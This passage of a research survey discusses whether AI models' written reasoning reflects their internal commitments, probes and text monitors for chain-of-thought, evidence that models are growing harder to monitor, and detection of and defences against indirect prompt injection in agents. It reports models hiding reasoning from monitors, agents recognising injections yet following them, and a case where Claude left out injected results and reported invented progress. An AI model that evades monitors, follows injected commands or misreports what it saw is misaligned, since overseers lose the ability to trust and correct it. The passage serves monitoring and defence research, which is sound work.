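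The researchers predicted each final answer from unfinished reasoning in three ways. They trained a probe that combined the model's vectors over all the text so far, using learned weights to count some tokens more than others. They also interrupted the reasoning and made the model answer at once. Finally, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning as a text monitor and name the answer the model had settled on, or reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet show one.

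On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began close to chance and improved at similar rates. To put a number on this, the researchers divided each trace into twentieths and compared how fast accuracy was rising:

$$\text{performativity} = \big|\,\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}\,\big|$$

If the monitor's accuracy rose steadily from 0.20 to 0.90 over a trace while the probe's rose from 0.80 to 0.95, the slopes would be 0.70 and 0.15, and the performativity would be 0.55. These are the real averages:

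| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is large for DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose figure for hard questions is still about half its figure for easy ones. The measure also ignores any constant gap between the probe and the monitor. A probe that stayed exactly 20 points ahead of the monitor would score zero, even though the text would be behind the whole time.

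The "N/A" option also affects the comparison. The researchers offered it so that Gemini wouldn't work out the answer itself, which it could probably do for many MMLU questions. The gap therefore measures how late the text reveals an answer. A monitor that also used its own knowledge might predict the answer much earlier.

On a history question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90% confident from the first step, yet DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% as the model went through the choices. At step 38 the model corrected its use of Python 2 rules, and both the text and the probe switched to a different option. A monitor that had treated 90% confidence as final would have missed this change.

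The amount of unnecessary text also depended on the questions. The researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer. This saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU while keeping 97% of the usual accuracy, and 33% on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy.

Larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family had a readable answer earlier on MMLU, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance. The researchers attribute this to the same questions being easier for larger models. But the smaller models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, so they differ from it in more than size.

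Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when it continues as if the question were open after the model has become confident. They say in their summary that they do not mean deception by this. Training rewards these models mainly for correct final answers, so the text only has to be useful for reaching them. It doesn't need to be brief or state an answer promptly.

### When the text changes course

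Phrases such as "wait" and "aha" might seem especially performative when a model already has its answer. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation while answering MMLU questions. They then separated out the 215 of 522 traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout.

Traces in which the probe's confidence never dropped below 90% contained 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. The paper's abstract says that these changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but a ratio of about two to one doesn't support that. If both groups had the same number of steps, about 31% of the changes would fall in the confident traces. A "wait" is therefore some evidence that the answer was still open, but not strong evidence.

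Written reasoning also does not reliably show when the model's answer changed. In DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations in the text were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's output as in other windows. On GPQA-Diamond, this pattern did not appear. In GPT-OSS, the text tended to change before the probe's output did, as one would expect if writing down the doubt helped produce the new answer. The results also depended heavily on window size and on what counted as a shift, so the researchers drew no general conclusion about cause and effect.

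### Agreement at each step

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, from May 2026, covers more models and more kinds of task. It follows nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters through seven sets of reasoning problems, again with the question known from the start. At each step $t$, the researchers used the logit lens to read the probability $p_t$ of the right answer. They counted the model as committed if this exceeded 0.3, and checked whether the right answer had yet appeared in the text:

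$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\,(p_t > 0.3) = (\text{answer written by step } t)\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold or neither does. In the six-sentence calculation of the price of two kettles, "£38" first appears in sentence 4. If the lens favoured it from sentence 3 onwards, only one condition would hold at sentence 3, and agreement would be 5/6, or about 0.83.

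Average agreement was 61.9%. Of about 168,000 mismatch events, 58.0% were what the paper calls *confabulated steps*, where the text continues but the lens reading barely changes. The researchers interpret these as reasoning written after the model has committed.

Some steps counted as confabulated may not be. In the kettle example, a logit lens could give "38" a low probability at the end of the fifth sentence, "Wait, is the £5 off each kettle?", because the next word is "It", even though the model has already written £38. The formula would record a mismatch, and if the probability stayed low, the step would count as confabulated. Yet the model would only be checking an answer that any reader could see.

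Several of the paper's figures suggest that this happens. A second readout, which moves a vector into a different prompt to see what it conveys, found the answer in about a quarter of the steps where the lens did not. In about 85% of the confabulated steps, the model had not locked onto the answer at least two steps before writing it. Agreement was almost unrelated to a separate measure of early commitment ($\rho = 0.05$), although lower agreement tended to go with a longer delay between commitment and text ($\rho = -0.48$). The 61.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models commit to an answer before they write it.

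The scores for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam questions, are also erratic. Three Qwen2.5 models scored 0.895, 0.193 and 0.897 in order of size. A measurement problem seems more likely than a real difference in how the middle model reasons.

The interventions are more convincing. Replacing the text of steps that the paper classed only as confabulated changed final accuracy by 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps hurt accuracy more. Cutting the reasoning off at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random one. Part of that advantage could come from the steps' position, since a later cut leaves more reasoning in place. Still, the replacement test is good evidence that a lot of reasonable-looking text contributes nothing to the answer.

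The paper also reports that agreement tended to be lower where reasoning helped more, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 pairings of a model with a problem set. That correlation depends heavily on ProsQA, a set of planning problems with an average agreement of only 0.27, and a rank-based version was not statistically significant. The result therefore conflicts less than it seems to with that of Boppana and colleagues, who found the closest match between text and answer on hard questions. On GPQA-Diamond, which both studies used, agreement averaged 0.78, the highest of the seven sets. The low agreement on ProsQA still needs explaining.

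Further training can change the kind of mismatch without removing it. In Qwen2.5-32B, 57.6% of mismatch events were confabulated steps and 7.1% were confident contradictions between the lens and the text. In the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the shares were 37.4% and 28.9%. A monitor designed to find padding would be less suited to the second model.

### An early answer as a warning sign

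If a model has an answer before it could have worked it out, the answer may have come from somewhere else. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Self-Commitment Latency*, using 50 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters solved each problem twice, once normally and once with the line "Hint: the answer is X" added to the prompt.

The researchers cut the reasoning every 30 tokens and forced five short answers at each cut. They wrote $c(t)$ for the share of these that matched the model's own final answer, so four matches out of five give 0.8. The *latency* is the fraction of the reasoning the model has written when $c(t)$ first reaches that level:

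$$\tau = \min\{\,t/T : c(t) \ge 0.8\,\}$$

The method needs no answer key, unlike an earlier one called TRACE, which checks when unfinished reasoning first earns a high reward.

The median latency was 0.727 without the hint and 0.032 with it. Latency distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.878. The AUROC rose to 0.931 on the 40 problems that the model got right both times, so the method was not just detecting wrong answers.

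An absence of reversals in a model's reasoning is no reason for suspicion. Shen and colleagues originally expected $c(t)$ to fall at times in honest reasoning, as the model revised a guess, but not in reasoning based on a hint. A measure of such falls had an AUROC of 0.520, which is hardly better than guessing. In most honest traces, the model stayed uncertain and then settled, without first moving towards its final answer and away again.

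The hint stayed in the prompt when the researchers forced the early answers, so the model could simply copy it. This makes a low latency almost inevitable whenever the hint works. The experiment therefore shows that the answer was available early, not that the model ignored its own calculation. A copied answer would also look the same as a remembered one. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 often has its answer from the start without any hint, so a monitor based on latency would flag traces constantly. For this reason, Shen and colleagues recommend comparing traces with honest ones on the same kind of task and using the result to choose which traces to examine more closely.

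### Reading vectors alongside the text

A monitor with access to the model's vectors can use them as well as the text. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tested this on seven reasoning models, using prompts that might lead to harmful replies. Depending on the model and dataset, the reasoning and the final reply disagreed about harm in 3% to 12% of cases. In some of these, the reasoning looked safe but the reply was harmful.

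The researchers trained probes to predict whether the reply would be harmful and applied them at every token, which gives a *probe trajectory*. Readings from single tokens jumped about too much to be useful. The researchers therefore kept the highest value so far in each component of the probe's internal vector $z$:

$$\bar z_t = \max_{1 \le i \le t} z_i$$

If one component has the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, the pooled version has the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, so the probe can still use a strong signal from earlier in the reasoning. Across models and kinds of training data, pooled probes had an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.720 for single-token probes.

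Three language models that read the reasoning and predicted the harmfulness of the reply scored between 0.660 and 0.878. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, which had training examples for the task and could use the prompt as well as the reasoning.

The shape of the trajectory helped most when an ordinary pooled probe did badly. On a dataset it hadn't been trained on, the probe for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model had an AUROC of 0.307, so it ranked replies in the wrong order more often than not. A classifier using features of the whole trajectory, such as its trend and peaks, raised this to 0.802 with the original training data and to 0.933 with examples from the new dataset. For Qwen3-4B, the ordinary probe already scored 0.875, and trajectory features didn't improve on that without examples from the new dataset.

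When the text looked safe but the reply was harmful, both kinds of probe caught only about 40% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%. That still makes them a useful addition to a text monitor, which has little evidence to use in such cases. The average trajectories for safe and harmful replies began to separate around when the prompt ended and the reasoning started. The reasoning stage therefore contained information about the model's eventual behaviour even when the written reasoning was misleading.

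### Where the text does the work

The best argument for monitoring written reasoning is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved no multi-step arithmetic problems without writing out its reasoning, so it can't have finished those calculations before it began to write. Its intermediate results have to appear in the text, where a monitor can read them.

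Wenshuo Wang makes the opposing case in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), arguing that researchers should treat the sequence of internal states as the reasoning itself and the text as a partial view of it. One piece of evidence is that meaningless filler tokens can preserve much of the benefit of written steps on some tasks, so the text may help more by giving the model extra computation than through its content. This can't fully explain the benefit in mathematics, where Scalena and colleagues changed most of GPT-OSS's answers by altering half of the numbers in the earlier part of its reasoning. Wang also accepts that written reasoning is most informative when a task requires explicit steps, including when a harmful behaviour requires them.

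Results from December 2025 supported monitoring written reasoning in practice. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. By this measure, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

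Longer reasoning can be easier to monitor even if the model writes much of it after settling on an answer. A monitor looking for misbehaviour needs the relevant fact to appear somewhere in the text, and longer text gives it more chances to appear. The order matters more to someone who wants to stop the model before it acts on its decision.

### Monitorability in late 2026

The argument from necessity weakens as models become able to do more without writing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

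The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which covers a wider range of tasks, puts Astra's limit at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because the model solved nearly everything in the test. The same forecasters had earlier expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028.

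Because these results come from forced answers, they don't show what a model has already decided when it is free to write. Astra might still work through a 20-minute problem in writing if allowed to. But a monitor can no longer assume that the written reasoning must contain the work just because the problem is that hard. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that by September, safety researchers were already saying Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text.

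Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They tracked two quantities, how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control the content of its written reasoning. Unwritten reasoning improved with some changes to a model's architecture and with lower *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

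$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_j\Big)$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss on token $j$, as in the training experiments. The small GPT-2 model with a loss of 3.28 had a perplexity of about 27, so it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of the first stage of training, so the ability to reason without text grows as a by-product of making models better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link.

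Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The OpenAI researchers call both quantities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. AISI also found that recent models have more control over their reasoning. They are better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's tests used explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

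Developers may be able to counteract part of this trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less transparent. It also helped monitors predict unsafe replies from models that had not lost transparency. The reward makes reasoning less likely to contradict the reply, but it gives a model no incentive to decide later, because an explanation written entirely after the decision can predict the reply perfectly.

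## Prompt injection: judgments formed while reading untrusted text

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise some kettle reviews on a website. In one review, the reviewer asks any AI model reading the page to finish with a poem about tea. The user didn't ask for a poem, so the assistant should leave it out. The reviewer's request is an *indirect prompt injection*, an instruction that someone other than the user has placed in material the model reads. Injections are more dangerous for *agents*, models that act through tools such as email or a web browser, because an agent that follows one might send a message or move money.

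A warning about untrusted text can affect what the model stores at the line about the poem only if the warning comes before that line. A later warning can only affect how the model uses what it stored.

Before it replies, the model may represent that the review contains an instruction, that the instruction is suspicious, or that the summary will end with a poem. It can represent one of these without the others. For example, if it mistakes the line for the user's own request, it would represent an instruction without any suspicion. It might also find the line suspicious and still write the poem.

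### Detecting that an instruction is present

An early version of the approach appeared in *Get my drift?* (2024). Its researchers saved the vector at the last token twice, once when the model had read only the user's task and again when it had also read the outside text:

$$\Delta^{l} = x^{l}_{\text{task and text}} - x^{l}_{\text{task}}$$

The difference shows how far the outside text has moved the model's internal state. The researchers trained classifiers to tell whether this movement followed an injected task or ordinary text.

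*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) extended this kind of detection to agents that read many tool results over several turns. The researchers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments for tasks such as banking and travel. They treated every turn on which the agent had to respond as a *detection point* and labelled it "exposed" if the latest tool result contained an injected instruction, whether or not the agent followed it.

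The probes read the vector just after the marker that opens the agent's turn, before the agent had written any reasoning. By then the agent knew the user's task, but nobody had asked it whether the tool result was trustworthy. However, two of the four system prompts contained extra safety guidance, so some of the agents already had a reason to be careful.

The researchers trained the probes on 8 of 92 combinations of system prompt, environment and attack type, and tested them on 16 in which all three elements were new. The probes' AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 for eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. The probe scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each model's best layer by its score on the same test set.

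The signal also transferred to two other benchmarks, where a probe for Qwen3-8B scored 0.965, and to Chinese, where a version trained only in English scored 0.940. The Qwen3-8B probe did about as well on other models' transcripts as those models' own probes did. This suggests that the signal depends mainly on the text, not on which model produced it. A small open model could therefore help monitor a model whose vectors are inaccessible.

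These probes don't show when the model formed the judgment, because they read only the end of the prompt. The model could have marked the injected line while reading it, the way Llama-70B marks matching items in a list, or it could have found the line by attending back from the end.

### What a high score can conceal

A detector can score almost perfectly without recognizing malicious content. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied a model that operates a computer from screenshots. Their probe separated clean screenshots from ones with a malicious banner, with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the banner's text with gibberish of the same length, in the same font and position. The probe scored 0.489 at distinguishing malicious banners from gibberish ones, no better than guessing. With only 20 test pairs, the study may have missed some sensitivity to content,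 but most of the original score evidently came from the presence of a banner.

A classifier that never saw the model's vectors scored 1.000 on both kinds of text injection, while the probe scored 0.705 and 0.771. The classifier used the step number, the total number of steps, the length of the prompt and the change in length from the clean version. Its perfect score was inevitable because an injection always made the prompt longer than the clean version, which a working monitor wouldn't have. The result shows that the dataset could be solved without reading the injected text, but not that the probe solved it that way.

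*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used attention patterns to detect injections in six models, with an AUROC of 1.000. A detector trained on one of the paper's six standard attack types also scored 1.000 on the other five. However, all six types ended with the same fixed sentences about output format, so a detector could succeed by recognising those sentences, and the transfer test would not reveal this.

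Dong and colleagues address the objection that their probe relies on accidental features. With few training examples, the probe did much better on familiar settings than on new ones, as one would expect if it did, but the gap narrowed as they added examples. This is good evidence against cues peculiar to the training settings, but it doesn't rule out a cue common to injections in general. In Qwen3.5-9B, the probe worked best at the second of 32 layers, which suggests a fairly simple cue.

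To find out what the probes detected, the researchers wrote 128 possible explanations and asked each model to choose between opposite versions of each one at the start of its reasoning. They then checked which of the model's answers best matched both the probe's scores and the true labels. "Prompt-injection risk is present" ranked between 3rd and 87th. For two Qwen models, the best match was the explanation that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond. Those probes may therefore detect that an instruction is present more than they detect suspicion of it. Because the method asks the model for a judgment, the answers may include evaluations that the model formed only when asked.

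### Search results that a model marked as fake

The Jacobian lens, which lists words that a vector makes the model more likely to output, shows suspicion more directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which an automated auditor told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever interested it. Claude looked for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models.

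At a position inside those results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "false", "fraud" and "poison". Nobody had asked Claude whether the results were genuine, and the causal mask prevents later text from influencing that position, so these words are evidence that Claude formed an evaluation while reading. In the published description, the results contain false claims rather than a command, so the words show suspicion of the material and don't depend on an instruction being present.

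Claude didn't warn the user about the results. It left them out of its reply and reported invented progress in interpretability instead. When the user asked whether it had seen the results, the lens showed words such as "honest" and "disclosure". The researchers say that Claude omitted the results because it recognised the injection. That is plausible, but they did not remove the recognition and check whether the reply changed. This is also a single case, and "fake" could mean that Claude had noticed a staged test. The same word appeared in the blackmail scenario, where the model often went on to say it was being tested.

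### Whether the model will follow the instruction

An injection detector that blocks everything it finds will block many requests that the model would have handled correctly. Qin and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a simple prompt asking it to classify the sentiment of a text, and inserted instructions to output something else. Qwen ignored 322 of the 500 injections. The researchers therefore trained separate probes to detect an injection and to predict whether the model would follow it.

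Both probes use how each attention head divides its attention at the last token of the prompt. If $S_{\text{ins}}$ is the share that goes to the trusted instructions and $S_{\text{data}}$ the share that goes to the untrusted text, then

$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A head that gives 30% of its attention to the instructions, 50% to the reviews and 20% to formatting marks has a $\rho$ of about 0.38. If an injected line draws another 15 points from the instructions to the reviews, $\rho$ falls to about 0.19.

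Among prompts with injections, the probe for an injection's presence predicted which injections would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the probe trained on success. In Qwen3-8B, the presence probe used about 10 attention heads per task, while the success probe typically used between 100 and 300. Blocking a prompt only when both probes fired reduced needless refusals in the sentiment task from 100% to 12.4% and let through successful attacks in 1.6% of cases.

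Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, later tested whether existing detectors measure the same thing. They adapted five methods to the same prompts and ran them on two models. Each prompt gave a trusted task and then the outside text, with no warning about injections. For each model, they compared 2,000 attacks with 1,000 harmless prompts and calculated separate AUROCs for the attacks the model followed and those it didn't.

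| What the method reads | Qwen, followed | Qwen, not followed | Gemma, followed | Gemma, not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of an injection (PIShield) | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attack-related concepts (Jacobian lens) | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention leaving the trusted task (Attention Tracker) | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Outside text resembling a system prompt | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
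| Exposure (Dong and colleagues) | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

The first two methods were better at detecting attacks that failed, and the other three were better at detecting attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the first two track *recognition*, or whether the model represents the text as suspicious, while the others track the text's *influence* on the coming response. The Jacobian lens alone did little better than guessing at detecting the attacks that Gemma followed.

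The exposure probe scored 0.836 overall for Qwen and 0.683 for Gemma, well below the results on AgentDojo. The harmless prompts here used the same template as the attacks, which removes some easy cues. But Gupta and Tembey also adapted a method designed for agents to single prompts, which may partly explain the lower scores.

The split between followed and ignored attacks could also depend on how the researchers built their dataset. To get more successful attacks, they added standard text to some that had failed. Attacks with this added text made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. The exposure probe's advantage on successful attacks was also much larger for Gemma (0.239 against 0.061), so the added text may explain part of it. This explanation is less likely for Attention Tracker, whose advantage was almost the same in both models. The Jacobian-lens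 version also used readings from the response, so its scores aren't based entirely on the period before the answer.

Dong and colleagues provide clearer evidence that a model can recognise an attack and still follow it. When they repeatedly rewrote injections until an agent complied, the original probes still detected exposure almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma. They also examined 634 exposed turns flagged by the Qwen3-8B probe. Gupta and Tembey report that the agent acknowledged the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action in 47.0% of these turns, and never mentioned the risk in another 30.9%.

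### Who the model takes to be speaking

A model may follow an injected line because it represents the line as coming from the user. Prompts contain labels that separate system instructions, the user's messages and tool results. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses probes to measure how a model represents these sources. The probes were trained to identify the label from the model's internal vectors, with the same passages of web text placed under every label so that they could not rely on wording.

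They then labelled real users' messages as tool results. In four models, the probes still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. How the text sounded had a larger effect than its label.

In a further test, an agent had to summarise web pages that contained an unauthorised command. The command stayed the same across 1,000 attempts, but the text around it varied. The researchers measured how strongly the command's tokens registered as user text. The agent followed the command in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest readings and 70% in the group with the highest.

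This is good evidence that a judgment formed during reading predicts what the model does later, because nothing after the command can affect the vectors at its tokens. It is weaker evidence that the judgment causes the later behavior, because the surrounding text could have made the command more persuasive in other ways, and the researchers did not patch the role signal alone.

Models might trust text more because it arrives as tool output. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) speculates that they learn this trust because search results and program outputs in their training are usually correct. A model could then extend its trust in the facts in a tool result to an instruction inside it.

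### A warning before or after the text

If the judgment made during reading determined the outcome, a warning should work best before the untrusted text, where it can affect that judgment. The available evidence mostly points the other way. Dong and colleagues tested several defences on their eight hardest combinations from two held-out environments. One put a warning in the system prompt, before any tool result. Another added a reminder to the end of every tool result. A third used the exposure probe, and when the probe fired, it started the model's reasoning with a short note about injections. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

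| Model | No defence | Warning before | Reminder after | Note in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 38.8% | 18.2% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 8.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 31.2% | 7.6% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 44.0% | 26.3% | 15.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The reminder worked better than the earlier warning in four models, equally well in one and slightly worse in the smallest. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position. The reminder appeared once for every tool result, so a reminder after one result also came before the next. The reminder was also closer to the point where the agent had to act.

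The note in the reasoning is more informative about whether later text can override early judgments. The agent has already read the injection when the probe fires, so the note can't alter the vectors at that text. Attack success rates still fell to 7% or less in every model, so later text could usually override whatever the models had stored about the injected instruction. Most of this protection came from the note itself, since adding it on every turn worked about as well. Using the probe to decide when to add the note mainly preserved performance on ordinary tasks. With Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 69.1% of those tasks when the probe was used and 54.3% when the note was added on every turn.

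Repeating the user's request after the outside text is a common defence. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) notes that people sometimes call it the *sandwich defence*, because the text sits between two copies of the instruction. Qin and colleagues tested it by adding one feature at a time to their prompts. In the sentiment task, repeating the instruction after the text reduced successful attacks on Qwen3-8B from 50 out of 500 to none. An earlier change moved the original instruction from the user's message to the system prompt. This should have given it more authority, but successful attacks rose from 178 to 265. The instruction came before the text in both of those versions.

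Across four tasks, the repetition helped the larger models most. The researchers scored each prompt as 1 minus the average probability of success that their probe predicted, a measure that closely tracked the real success rates. The repetition raised this score from 0.455 to 0.748 for Qwen3-32B, but only from 0.405 to 0.473 for Qwen3-0.6B. Reading comprehension had the highest scores overall, and it was the only task in which part of the user's request (the question) always came after the text. The researchers attribute the high scores to the task itself, in which the model is instructed to treat the passage as a source of answers, but the position of the question could also have contributed.

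All of these comparisons keep the first instruction and add a second. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which concerns agents that manage computer networks, has the same design. One condition puts a safety notice before the untrusted text, and another adds a reminder after it. None of these comparisons moves a single warning from before the text to after it while leaving everything else unchanged.

Even that experiment could not isolate the early judgment. A warning before the text can change what the model stores as it reads, but the model can also attend to the warning again when it replies. A warning after the text can only work in the second way, though it has the advantage of being recent. Ye and colleagues found that text registers less strongly as a system instruction the later it comes in a prompt, which might weaken a late warning. Late reminders still work, which suggests that this effect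 is small or that a reminder doesn't need system-level authority.

Early judgments could make models more or less vulnerable to injection, but neither effect has been established. Taking a command for the user's own words could raise the risk, as the role readings suggest, while marking it as suspicious could lower the risk, which would fit the stronger recognition signals for attacks that fail. But blatant attacks may just be easier both to recognise and to refuse. Activation patching could separate these explanations. An experimenter would run the same injection with and without a preceding warning, then copy only the vectors at the untrusted text from the run with the warning into the run without it. If the attack then succeeded less often, the judgment stored during reading would be protecting the model.

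## Elicitation: how the order and form of asking change what comes out

*Elicitation* means getting a model to reveal what it knows, believes or prefers. The result depends on what the model reads first and how it must reply. The causal mask explains some of the effects of order. The effects of form are harder to interpret, because a different way of asking can either uncover a judgment the model already had or cause it to make a new one.

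### A passage before or after the options

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (January 2026) tested 21 models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice reading tests with four options per question. The models averaged 69.26% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.54% when it came after them, a drop of 14.72 points with the same text.

Suppose the passage is the kettle review, and the question asks which part failed, with "lid", "handle", "switch" and "spout" as options. If the model has already read the review, its vectors at "handle" can record that this option fits. With $C$ for the passage, $Q$ for the question and $O$ for the options, the vectors at the options are

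$$h_O = f(C, Q, O)\ \text{ with the passage first}, \qquad h_O = f(Q, O)\ \text{ with the passage last}$$

When the passage comes last, the representations of the options contain nothing about it. The last token of the prompt can still attend to everything, but the model then has to match the options to the passage at that one token. The models mostly failed to do this and scored about the same as with no passage at all.

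The researchers tested two other explanations. Unfamiliarity with the reversed order seems to explain little, since five worked examples in that order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The models also don't seem to forget the options while reading the passage. They could repeat them 94.7% of the time, slightly more often than in the normal order.

Models without a strict left-to-right rule provide a further check. Flan-T5, which lets every token of the prompt attend to every other, lost only 2.3 points. Dream, a seven-billion-parameter model that allows attention in both directions within a block of text, lost almost nothing. BERT and similar models showed no gap, but the paper's appendix likens their results to those of small models that answered almost at random, so their results are weak evidence.

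The researchers also intervened on the vectors and the prompt:

| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.26% |
| Passage first, options blocked from attending to it | 42.46% |
| Passage last | 54.54% |
| Passage last, option vectors patched in from the passage-first run | 60.49% |
| Passage last, options repeated after it | 62.76% |

Patching recovered about 40% of the loss, and repeating the options recovered about 56%. The causal mask at the options therefore explains a good part of the effect, but perhaps not all of it. The reversed prompt also moves the question in front of the passage, and the experiment doesn't separate the two changes. Blocking attention lowered accuracy well below the passage-last score, so it must do more damage than changing the order.

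Written reasoning halved the gap to 7.47 points because each new token can attend to both the options and the passage. In Google's Gemini 3 Flash, it cut the gap from 11.84 points to 1.97.

### A question before or after the evidence

The same researchers gave ten models five passages, only one of which contained the answer. The overlap between the models' answers and the correct wording was 15.14 points lower on a 100-point scale when the question came before the passages. Putting the question first ought to have helped with eager evaluation, because the model could judge the evidence as it read.

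*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that read images, comparing prompts with the question before and after the image. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question correctly in 27.0% of question groups with the question first and 35.1% with the question last. Four of the five models showed a similar gap, and Gemma 3 27B did not.

Asking the question before the image changed how the model represented the image. With the question first, the vectors at the image had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with those for the image alone, compared with 0.91 when the question came last. A value of 1 would mean the vectors pointed in exactly the same direction. The small shift in the question-last version came from the system prompt, which precedes the image in both versions.

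The researchers then blocked the answer token from attending directly to one part of the prompt at a time:

| Attention blocked | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| To the question | +0.4 points | −5.6 points |
| To the image | −9.6 points | 0.0 points |

When the question came before the image, the model answered mainly from the image and made no measurable direct use of the question. When the question came after, the model used it directly, and the question's tokens had presumably already gathered the relevant information from the image. Seeing the question before the evidence is evidently not enough if the model makes too little use of the question when it answers. Repeating the question on both sides of the image recovered most of the loss from putting it first.

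Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the whole prompt so that every part of the second copy could draw on all of the first. In tests on seven models in early 2025, this significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and harmed none. Gains on multiple choice were larger when the options came before the question. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, which rules out extra computing time as the explanation. When the models reasoned step by step, they often began by restating the request anyway, and repetition helped in 5 of 28 tests and hurt in 1.

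### Which evidence counts most

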